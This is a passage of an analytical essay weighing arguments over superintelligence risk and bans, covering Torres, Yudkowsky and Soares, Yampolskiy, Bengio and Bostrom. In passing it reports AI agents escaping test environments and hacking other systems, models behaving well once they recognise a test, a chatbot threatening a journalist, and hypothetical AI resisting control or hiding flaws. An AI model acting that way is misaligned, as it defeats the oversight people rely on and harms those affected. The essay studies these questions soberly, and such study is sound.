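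But people who share a belief can still disagree about what to do. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked about being grouped with cosmists, whom he says he has never met.

Gebru's own account also includes exceptions. She told Truthdig that Hinton and Bengio came from deep learning research and hadn't belonged to the group, and she was dismayed when Bengio began to warn of extinction. If people outside the seven movements can share the fear, then asking for a pause isn't a sign of wanting a posthuman future. The argument works for MIRI because MIRI has stated what future it wants, but it can't simply be extended to everyone who signed the March 2023 letter.

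Brennan also thinks Torres confuses thought experiments with plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to suffer 50 years of torture than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Philosophers often discuss repugnant cases like this, and Brennan sees little sign that anyone has acted on the conclusions of these.

Yudkowsky's support for military strikes to enforce a treaty is a practical proposal, and Torres condemns it because it could lead to nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and asks how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force. That question is harder to avoid now that Torres has called for a permanent ban.

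Häggström, who writes mostly from the safety side, used to find it absurd to group safety with acceleration, but Torres's arguments made the idea more understandable to him. He accepts that the heads of the leading AI companies endorse safety and then race ahead, and that safety researchers long avoided talking about slowing down.

But Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of deception. Hinton had said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres cut the last 14 words of the sentence, in which Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". If so, the cut was seriously misleading, because a reader would have thought Hinton was dismissing present harms. Gebru had reason to suspect him of that, since she recalls him telling CNN that her concerns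 were minuscule compared with his, but that wouldn't justify shortening the quotation.

### When an idea's origin matters

Häggström calls the search for links between the seven movements and discredited ideas "grievance archaeology". He seems to have in mind the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of treating an idea's origin as if it settled whether the idea is true. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Although daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, the structure's origin didn't matter because other chemists could test it.

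Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both prominent eugenicists, developed much of the statistics of correlation. Researchers in AI ethics use the same statistics to detect racial bias, and the statistics' origin does not make their results less reliable.

An idea's origin counts when people have to take the idea on trust. If someone fears AI only because many experts do, it matters whether those experts reached their views independently, since a thousand people who all learned the idea on one web forum are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Gebru makes this kind of objection when she links Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Tegmark. If she is right, Bengio's opinion should count for less. But he also explained why a machine might resist control, and people can judge that argument for themselves.

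Origins are also relevant to predicting behaviour. The claim that safety researchers will support building advanced AI later is such a prediction, so it is fair to point out that many of them originally set out to build a safe superintelligence. Even so, people's stated intentions are usually better evidence than their movement's origins. The footnote is better evidence of MIRI's intentions than Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is.

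Ideas sometimes keep flaws from their origins. Early eugenicists used IQ tests to sort people into the fit and the "feeble-minded", and a researcher who defined general intelligence by such tests might repeat their mistakes. A critic can use this history to decide where to look for a flaw, but has to find it in the definition researchers use today.

Brennan comes close to the same fallacy. After quoting Torres's calls to slow or halt technological innovation, Brennan concludes that the whole critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres could be wrong about technology in general and still be right about MIRI. Torres's supporters might likewise point out that Brennan's essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Those ties are a reason to check how Brennan describes the movement, but they don't weaken Brennan's objection that people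 can hold one of the seven beliefs without the others.

### Three possible alliances

Häggström considers the three ways in which two of the groups could side against the third. All three have happened, at least briefly.

At the Munk debate, Melanie Mitchell, from the ethics camp, and LeCun, from the acceleration camp, both denied that AI was an existential threat. Häggström found the pairing somewhat awkward, and Mitchell's and LeCun's reasons were incompatible.

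People who feared AGI sided with acceleration when they founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a version of Torres's charge that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. It argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. The history of those three companies gives that claim considerable support, whatever their founders believed about posthumans.

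Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against acceleration. He quotes a December 2022 appeal by Scott Alexander, written soon after users had learned to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Alexander wrote that people who wanted less racist AI and people who didn't want AI to kill them should get on the same side, because neither group would get what it wanted until AI companies could control their systems.

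The letter of March 2023 was a modest example of an alliance between AI ethics and AI safety, since the robot ethicist Alan Winfield and the head of MIRI both signed it. Andreessen treated the two groups as a common enemy in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, where he attacked "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

Each of these alliances formed around a different question. Mitchell and LeCun agreed about the danger, and the AI companies' founders agreed with accelerationists that a safe superintelligence would be worth having. Winfield and the head of MIRI didn't need to agree on either point, because the letter was only a call for a pause.

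## The claim that only a superintelligence that is never built is safe

Torres's case for a permanent ban rests on the belief that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. If Torres is right, the only safe superintelligence is one that nobody builds. That claim can mean at least three things, and someone may accept one and reject the others.

### What the claim can mean

If "safe" means free of all risk, the claim is true but trivial, and the same reasoning would rule out every bridge and vaccine. Hardly anyone argues this way on purpose, though Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* comes close, calling it unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" about controlling AI when so much is at stake. Nobody can have more than probabilistic confidence about a machine in the physical world, so a regulator who took the sentence literally would have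 to refuse any superintelligence, however good the evidence that it was safe.

The claim may instead be, as Yudkowsky and Soares hold, that nobody can make a superintelligence safe with present methods. This depends on what people know now, so it could stop being true if someone finds a better method, whether next year or in two hundred years. A ban based on this claim should then end.

The claim that no method could ever make a superintelligence safe is much stronger. A discovery could show that it had been wrong all along, but couldn't make it out of date. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has worked on AI safety for about 15 years at the University of Louisville, defends the claim. "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban," he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). Torres, who quotes Yampolskiy in Truthdig, thinks annihilation is inevitable if anyone ever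 builds a superintelligence.

Someone can demand a permanent ban without holding this stronger view. The protest group Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI to prevent mass unemployment as well as extinction, so it would have a reason to keep the ban even if the machines were safe. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban in September 2026, he cited company leaders' admissions that they were losing control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Those admissions concern companies' current AI.

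### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand zero risk, although the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sounds like a claim about every possible superintelligence. On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They doubt that such a proof is possible even in principle, because a proof covers only a description of the world, and the description may be wrong. For example, someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell. But attackers can change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, because real transistors don't behave exactly as the diagram describes.

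Yudkowsky and Soares approve of taking justified risks. If AI were a car, they write, they wouldn't be telling the driver to pull over because of a faulty seat belt. They would be shouting that the car was heading for a cliff. Their argument in the book goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them in detail.
2. Training shapes what a system does, but doesn't fix what it wants.
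3. A superintelligence that wanted the wrong things would take resources that people need to live, and people couldn't stop it.
4. After a failure like that, nobody gets a second attempt.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, hundreds of billions or more. Engineers write the program that adjusts these numbers during training, but nobody chooses them one by one, and researchers understand only a little of what the numbers do. When a chatbot threatens a journalist, its developers can train the model further and see whether it stops, but they can't look up a faulty line and delete it.

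The second premise is that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting sweet food, which used to be a good sign of energy, and later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted this from watching early humans eat fruit.

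They support the third premise with an analogy to chess. A person playing against the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need to hate anyone to be dangerous, because almost any large project uses energy and materials that people also need.

The fourth premise makes the problem different from most engineering. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study the crashes. AI developers can practise on weaker systems, but they eventually have to rely on their methods with the first system strong enough to overpower them, much as engineers have to rely on a space probe they can't repair after launch.

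Few AI researchers would dispute that engineers grow these systems. The weakest step in the argument is from the premise that training doesn't fix a system's goals to the conclusion that those goals will almost certainly be fatal to us. A system could miss its developers' target and still care enough about people to leave them alive and well. Yudkowsky and Soares think acceptable goals are a tiny fraction of possible ones, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward helpful behaviour. That may not be enough, but it should make some goals much more likely than others.

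The fourth premise also depends on how quickly AI improves. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers get one last chance to practise on a system very similar to the dangerous one. There will still be a first system that could win, and that ability may give it a reason to behave differently from its predecessors. But the developers would know much more about it than if AI had improved that far in a single step.

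### How MIRI gave up on building one

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected friendliness to be a small part of building an AI. MIRI then spent most of two decades working on friendliness. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the theory of how an idealised reasoner would pursue goals, and tried to help alignment research get started elsewhere. According to MIRI, it turned mainly to research that involved more engineering between 2017 and 2020, then spent several years reconsidering what to do. In 2022 Yudkowsky half-jokingly suggested that people accept their fate and think about how to "die with dignity".

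In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction (MIRI 2024). It made public communication and policy its top priority, partly because of this pessimism and partly because the release of ChatGPT had made people in many circles willing to discuss extinction. MIRI also reported more hope than before that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time".

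MIRI's leaders hadn't decided that a safe superintelligence was impossible. Yudkowsky once said he would feel very relaxed about people's chances if they had 200 years to work on alignment and no penalty for failing, but he now thinks they have neither. When he called building friendly AI "impossible" in 2008, he explained that he couldn't see any way to do it but had no proof that it couldn't be done. In May 2026, Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point.

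The reversal should count as some evidence, because MIRI had staked its reputation on solving the problem and had little to gain from admitting that it couldn't do so in time. But MIRI was a small institute that tried a few approaches, and it didn't prove that the problem can't be solved. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that without such a proof, early failure to solve a problem is weak evidence of how hard it is.

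### Can anyone test the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's case is untestable. A believer can treat an AI's bad behavior as confirmation, and can explain good behavior by saying that the AI is too weak to rebel or is pretending. Only building a superintelligence and seeing it leave everyone alive would settle the matter, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody should try that.

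Neither pessimists nor optimists can safely test their views of superintelligence, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be certain. But researchers can test some of the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument separately. One team could train a model to have a hidden goal, and another could try to find the goal without being told what it was. If teams could find such goals reliably, even in models that tried to hide them, the argument would be considerably weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares would make their case easier to judge if they said in advance which results of this kind would change their minds, and by how much.

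Incidents in 2026 gave the pessimists some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that this confirmed a prediction in his 2012 paper that AI would escape any confinement. He also said that every test report shows a model failing all its tests and the company releasing it anyway.

Even if he were right about the reports, the second premise is about what a model wants, and tests of behaviour don't settle that. An agent may break out of a test environment only because that is the quickest way to finish its task, and a model may behave well because it has recognised the test.

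Yudkowsky and Soares's premises support the claim that superintelligence is gravely dangerous much better than the claim that "everyone dies". Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can still favour a ban, but the decision then depends more on other things, such as how likely someone else is to build a superintelligence anyway.

### Yampolskiy's argument from principle

Yampolskiy also began by trying to make AI controllable, and he says it took him almost a decade to see that as hubris. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people won't find a safe design for a superintelligence because there isn't one to find. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down several people's arguments about AI risk into premises, gives his case at greater length. In shortened form, it is this:

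1. A superintelligence would go on learning and rewriting itself, and would deal with people who wanted to misuse it.
2. Guaranteeing its safety would be like writing the most complex software in history without a bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
4. With an existential risk, there is no second chance.
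5. Therefore nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay safe.

Yampolskiy compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. He says people who seek that guarantee are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", which would never make a mistake however much it changed.

Yampolskiy doesn't object to narrow AI, because its makers can list the mistakes it might make and test for each one. Gebru and Torres draw the same contrast between narrow and general systems in their testing argument, but they conclude only that nobody can show a general system to be safe, while Yampolskiy concludes that it can't be safe.

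Part of Yampolskiy's argument is about what it means to be in control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense would pull over at the first safe place. One that understood its passenger better might guess that the passenger needed a toilet, and drive to the next rest stop. One that thought it knew best would stop at a gym without being asked, because it had decided the passenger needed exercise. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less the passenger is in charge. Yampolskiy thinks people face this choice with a superintelligence. They can give it orders, which may be foolish or malicious, or they can let it decide.

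But people could lose control of a superintelligence without coming to harm, as Yampolskiy himself says. Babies don't control their parents, who are far more capable, and most babies are much safer with parents than without. He thinks people should mind being in that position even if the machine looks after them. They may well mind, but they would be objecting to a superintelligence that keeps them safe, which doesn't show that a safe one is impossible.

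Yampolskiy also cites mathematical proofs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running. Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues used this to show that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. They imagine a program that runs a second program to the end and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if the second program stops, so a method that could always tell whether the combination was harmful could also always tell whether the second program would stop, which Turing proved impossible.

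The proof is sound, but it concerns arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy notes. Engineers need to check only the program they intend to run, not every program anyone could write, and they can choose one that is easier to check. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can verify completely. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that people could check, though nobody knows how to build one.

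Another of his proofs holds that no person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This seems right, but safety doesn't require predicting every decision. A spectator who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, someone might have good reason to expect a machine to avoid killing people, even without knowing what else it will do.

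The best reply to Yampolskiy is a 2008 passage by Yudkowsky, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. Yudkowsky argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every mind that anyone could design, and "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He adds that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has ever created a safe human either. Employees steal and spouses cheat, and people survive this because they are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one person. That is a good reason to fear a superintelligence with the faults of an ordinary person, but it doesn't prove that every possible mind would have those faults.

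The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it looks. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break well-tested laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a comparable law that stops a powerful mind from remaining well disposed towards people. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible. He is right that they haven't met it, but the question is still open if neither side has a proof.

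A small risk also need not eventually lead to disaster if it falls quickly enough. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of avoiding one for 300 years would be only about 5%. But if the risk started at 1% and halved each year, perhaps because the machine aimed to be safe and became better at it, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever would be about 98%. These numbers are invented, and Yampolskiy expects self-modification to make the risk worse. The example shows only that the outcome depends on how quickly the risk falls, which his argument doesn't settle.

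Yampolskiy would say that 98% isn't good enough, since he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when everyone's life is at stake. That is again a demand for zero risk. His argument does show that nobody can guarantee safety, but it would take a further argument to show that disaster is certain. He has put the chance of extinction above 99%, and says he means the figure to express that control is impossible, not as a measurement. In an interview with Info-Tech, he gave a more modest reason for not making it 100%, saying that one of his proofs might contain a mistake.

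He hasn't always asked for a permanent ban. In 2020 he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also called for more money for safety research, because he thought people could make AI safer, even if never completely safe. Even in the 2026 interview he sometimes made the weaker claim. He doubted that anyone would get a friendly superintelligence "with methods we're currently using", and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with that.

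### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), ask what follows if failure really is certain. They imagine watching a rock climber who is bound to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will help her climb higher, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. They think AI may be in the same position:

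1. AI will fail badly at some point. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures are likely to postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore people shouldn't make AI safer.

Cappelen and colleagues call the conclusion highly implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle. They consider three kinds of reply, each denying a different premise. The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help it become more dangerous.

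**Optimism.** An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, because it requires more precision, whereas causing damage requires none. If people use powerful AI to protect themselves from powerful AI, even a brief period in which the protection falls behind could be disastrous. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger every year. Superman may be ahead nearly all the time, but the later Luthor gets ahead for a moment, the more damage he can do.

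Another reply is mitigation, which means reducing the damage when AI fails, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as preparing a treatment for a virus that an AI might spread. They doubt that such measures would help much against the worst disasters, since nobody can bring back the dead. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock face would both make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. If some AI safety measures are like these handles, the second premise may be false.

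**Holism.** Someone might also object that the argument looks only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the example works because you know the other attacks will happen whatever you do, but nobody knows that about AI disasters. A small disaster might frighten people into preventing a large one. AI that seems safe might also attract more investment, which would bring a large disaster sooner.

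This last reply is hard to reconcile with the first premise. If people can learn enough from a small disaster to prevent a large one, they might also learn enough from a near miss, or decide to stop. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of failing in any year, and a safety measure cuts this to 10%. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage, and each year of delay makes it 5% worse. The table gives the average damage from the first failure, counting the damage as zero if people stop using such AI before it fails.

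| When people stop | Without the safety measure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| After 20 years | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Never | 1.25 | 1.82 |

If people never stop developing advanced AI, the safety measure makes things worse, as Cappelen and colleagues say. But if they stop after ten years, the measure reduces the expected damage by about a quarter, so people who plan to stop soon should use it.

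The argument is strongest against people who treat safety measures as permission to keep building indefinitely. It gives no reason to oppose safety research that accompanies a halt, and it can't show that a superintelligence must be unsafe, because it assumes that AI will fail. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research, limits on hardware and a change in the kind of safety work people do as possible consequences, but they leave the choice open. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* sounds more decided, but its subtitle calls for a halt only until people have had a "necessary safety conversation".

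### Building something else

People who think a superintelligence would be unsafe often propose another kind of AI. Yampolskiy would have companies pick one problem, such as predicting how proteins fold, and train a model that does nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares would also consider allowing such narrow systems. Tegmark and his colleague Aguirre argue for "tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control.

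These proposals don't refute the claim that only an unbuilt superintelligence is safe. A program that folds proteins isn't better than people at nearly every cognitive task, so it isn't a superintelligence, and its safety isn't evidence about whether one could be safe. Tegmark and Aguirre accept the claim for now and offer a way to get many of the benefits of superintelligence without building it. Aguirre's ban is conditional, though. In *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency would limit the computing power that anyone could use for AI, and could raise the limit if there were something like "provable safety guarantees". But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a proof is probably impossible, a strict reading of the condition would make the ban permanent in practice.

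Bengio's proposal is a more serious challenge to the claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Asked whether a drug is likely to work, it would give a probability and its reasons, but it would have no preference about whether anyone took the drug. Without goals, it would have no reason to resist being switched off. The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't require goals, so a Scientist AI that far exceeded people at nearly every cognitive task would count as one. If it was also safe, it would be the single counterexample that Yudkowsky asked for.

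Nobody has built a superhuman Scientist AI, and there are reasons to doubt that it would stay harmless. A machine that only answers questions can still tell someone how to make a weapon. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened, and a short program could do the same automatically. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a summary that Yampolskiy quotes, judged that building tools instead of agents either wouldn't work or would run into much the same dangers.

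Bengio and his co-authors warn that hostile people could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and that defending against it might require a safe superintelligent agent. They don't know whether one is possible, and they would use their proposed Scientist AI to help human researchers find out. They think an untrusted AI agent would be a bad choice for this work because it might propose a design with a hidden flaw that served its own goals. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligent agent, but they leave open whether Yampolskiy is right that nobody ever could.

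## Whether a superintelligence that worked as intended would be good

Even if alignment were solved and a company could build a superintelligence that reliably did what its makers intended, building it might still be wrong. The makers could intend something terrible, and even kind makers could change people's lives in ways nobody had agreed to. But refusing to build it would have a downside too, and how large that downside is depends partly on what exactly would be bad about the end of humanity.

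### Three views of extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the answers into three groups. Torres first separates going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. The two can be judged separately, just as someone can dread dying without dreading being dead.

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. A machine that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill more people. But if everyone freely chose not to have children, and the last generation didn't suffer, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.

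On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only killing everyone would end the human future. The loss might consist of happy lives, unfinished science, art, or the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

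Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy the rest of nature. Most of them oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar would accept extinction only if people caused it by having no children.

Torres imagines a machine that uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. The table compares the three views' verdicts on that machine and on a violent one, and shows what each view implies about a permanent ban.

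| View | A machine kills everyone | A machine persuades everyone to have no children | Nobody ever builds a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Costs only the benefits to people who will live anyway |
| Further-loss | Terrible, often mainly because of the lost future | Terrible, though nobody dies early | May cost most of what the future could have contained |
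| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, better afterwards | Good | Depends on whether the machine would have reduced suffering |

The table shows what the views imply, not how many people hold them. Many people combine the views, and Torres bases claims about what "most" pro-extinctionists think on a few writers. Torres has some sympathy with all three views.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

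The best-known further-loss argument about technology comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people, for a total of 10^23 people at any one time. If each person lived for about a century, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost every second until people settled those stars. If people could live as software, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

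Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about developing technology as fast as possible, although this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

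If the future lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries, with 10^23 lives per century, it contains 10^30 lives. One percentage point of extra safety therefore saves 10^28 lives on average. A delay would have to last 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years, to lose that many. This break-even delay is 1% of the billion years, however many lives each century contains, so Bostrom's figure for lives per century could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the answer.

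The delay can be longer if survival is less certain, because it uses up part of a future that people may never have anyway. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. But if humanity would die out within a thousand years whatever happened, one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about ten years. The argument therefore depends on the future being very long and about as valuable late as early.

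On this view, a century-long pause would do almost no harm, but a permanent ban could be ruinous. Suppose people could never settle other stars without a superintelligence. A population of ten billion on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^17 lives, a ten-trillionth of the total above. Someone who only added up lives would then prefer a machine with a 99% chance of killing everyone to no machine, though waiting for a safer one would be far better than either. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only a superintelligence could take people to the stars. Bostrom doesn't claim this in his paper, which discusses advanced technology in general.

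On an equivalence view, these 10^30 people don't count, because nobody suffers by never existing. People who agree on the facts can therefore support opposite policies. Suppose two people agree that building a superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that fifty years of research would cut it to 1% but no further. The one who counts future lives would wait fifty years and then build. The one who holds the equivalence view would weigh the remaining risk, an expected 80 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people, against the benefits to people who were going to live anyway. If narrow medical programs could provide most of those benefits, this person might keep the ban forever. Both could campaign for the same moratorium for fifty years before they found out that they disagreed.

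### The case for haste

An equivalence view doesn't always favour a ban, because a superintelligence might do an enormous amount for people now alive. Bostrom made this point in 2003. Someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom (2026) returned to the problem 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone else alive today will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

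His simplest model compares building immediately with never building. Without a superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With one, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Roughly 0.07% of healthy people of that age in rich countries die each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building raises life expectancy when

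(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If the machine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for a safer machine. Bostrom therefore adds a starting risk that falls by a fixed proportion every year. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk from the machine enough to make up for that. The table applies his formula to nine cases.

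| Risk if people build now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Build now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Build now | Wait 9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Slow progress on safety can be a reason to hurry, because waiting then achieves little. Rapid progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. The wait is longer if people care less about the distant future, and usually shorter if life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer.

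Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, since they can then study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. He also thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and many of them don't have time to wait. Among other risks of pausing, he fears that politicians could keep extending a pause until it was effectively a permanent ban.

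### What the life-expectancy sums leave out

The 97% figure is an average over the whole population. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. Under the model, it would therefore also be worth launching a machine that was certain to kill nearly 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would compare that to surgery. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a launch, and says the paper supports no particular policy, but the example shows that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

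The result also depends on how much people want to live for centuries. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so he tests a mild aversion to such gambles, based on a figure from health economics. If lifespans are treated as fixed for simplicity, someone with that degree of aversion would refuse the coin flip but accept a 93% risk of immediate death for a chance at 1,400 years of life, though many people would surely refuse both.

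In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström predicts that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their children and parents, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the young want more time for the old and the old want more safety for the young. A wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died doesn't cancel out this way.

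In the online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but left them out because the paper was already long, and might never get to them. When a reader on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration, he replied that he wouldn't argue that its moral stance was correct, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. The 2003 paper contains another part, a calculation in which a delay of a few decades hardly matters.

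The case for haste is also weaker if better medicine doesn't require a superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without one, it might make sense to wait fifty years. Grace's suggestion that narrow systems could do a lot for longevity therefore matters more to his argument than it may seem. If she is right, people could have much of the benefit he expects from a superintelligence without building one.

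### When AI counts as humanity

An aligned superintelligence might also leave no people alive, if its makers wanted something else to replace us. Whether that would be human extinction depends on what "human" means. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include intelligent machines built on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. If machines with that status replaced us, humanity would survive under this definition.

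Torres accepts that Greaves and MacAskill could still call such an event a horrible catastrophe, because billions of people would have died early. But two people who promise to prevent human extinction may be promising different things, and perhaps only one of them would object to a future without *Homo sapiens*.

Some people welcome such a future. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace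 humanity.

The argument from evolution is poor. Even if machines would outcompete us, that wouldn't make their victory good, just as the success of a virus doesn't make an epidemic good. A better argument starts from well-being. If machines could be conscious and much happier than people, and there could be far more of them, replacing us might increase total happiness. This argument depends on several things that nobody knows, including whether machines can be happy at all. Someone who believed it would also have good reason to wait, because replacing conscious people with unconscious machines would be an irreversible mistake. And it gives no reason to build a misaligned superintelligence, which would pursue its own goals whether or not they made anyone happy.

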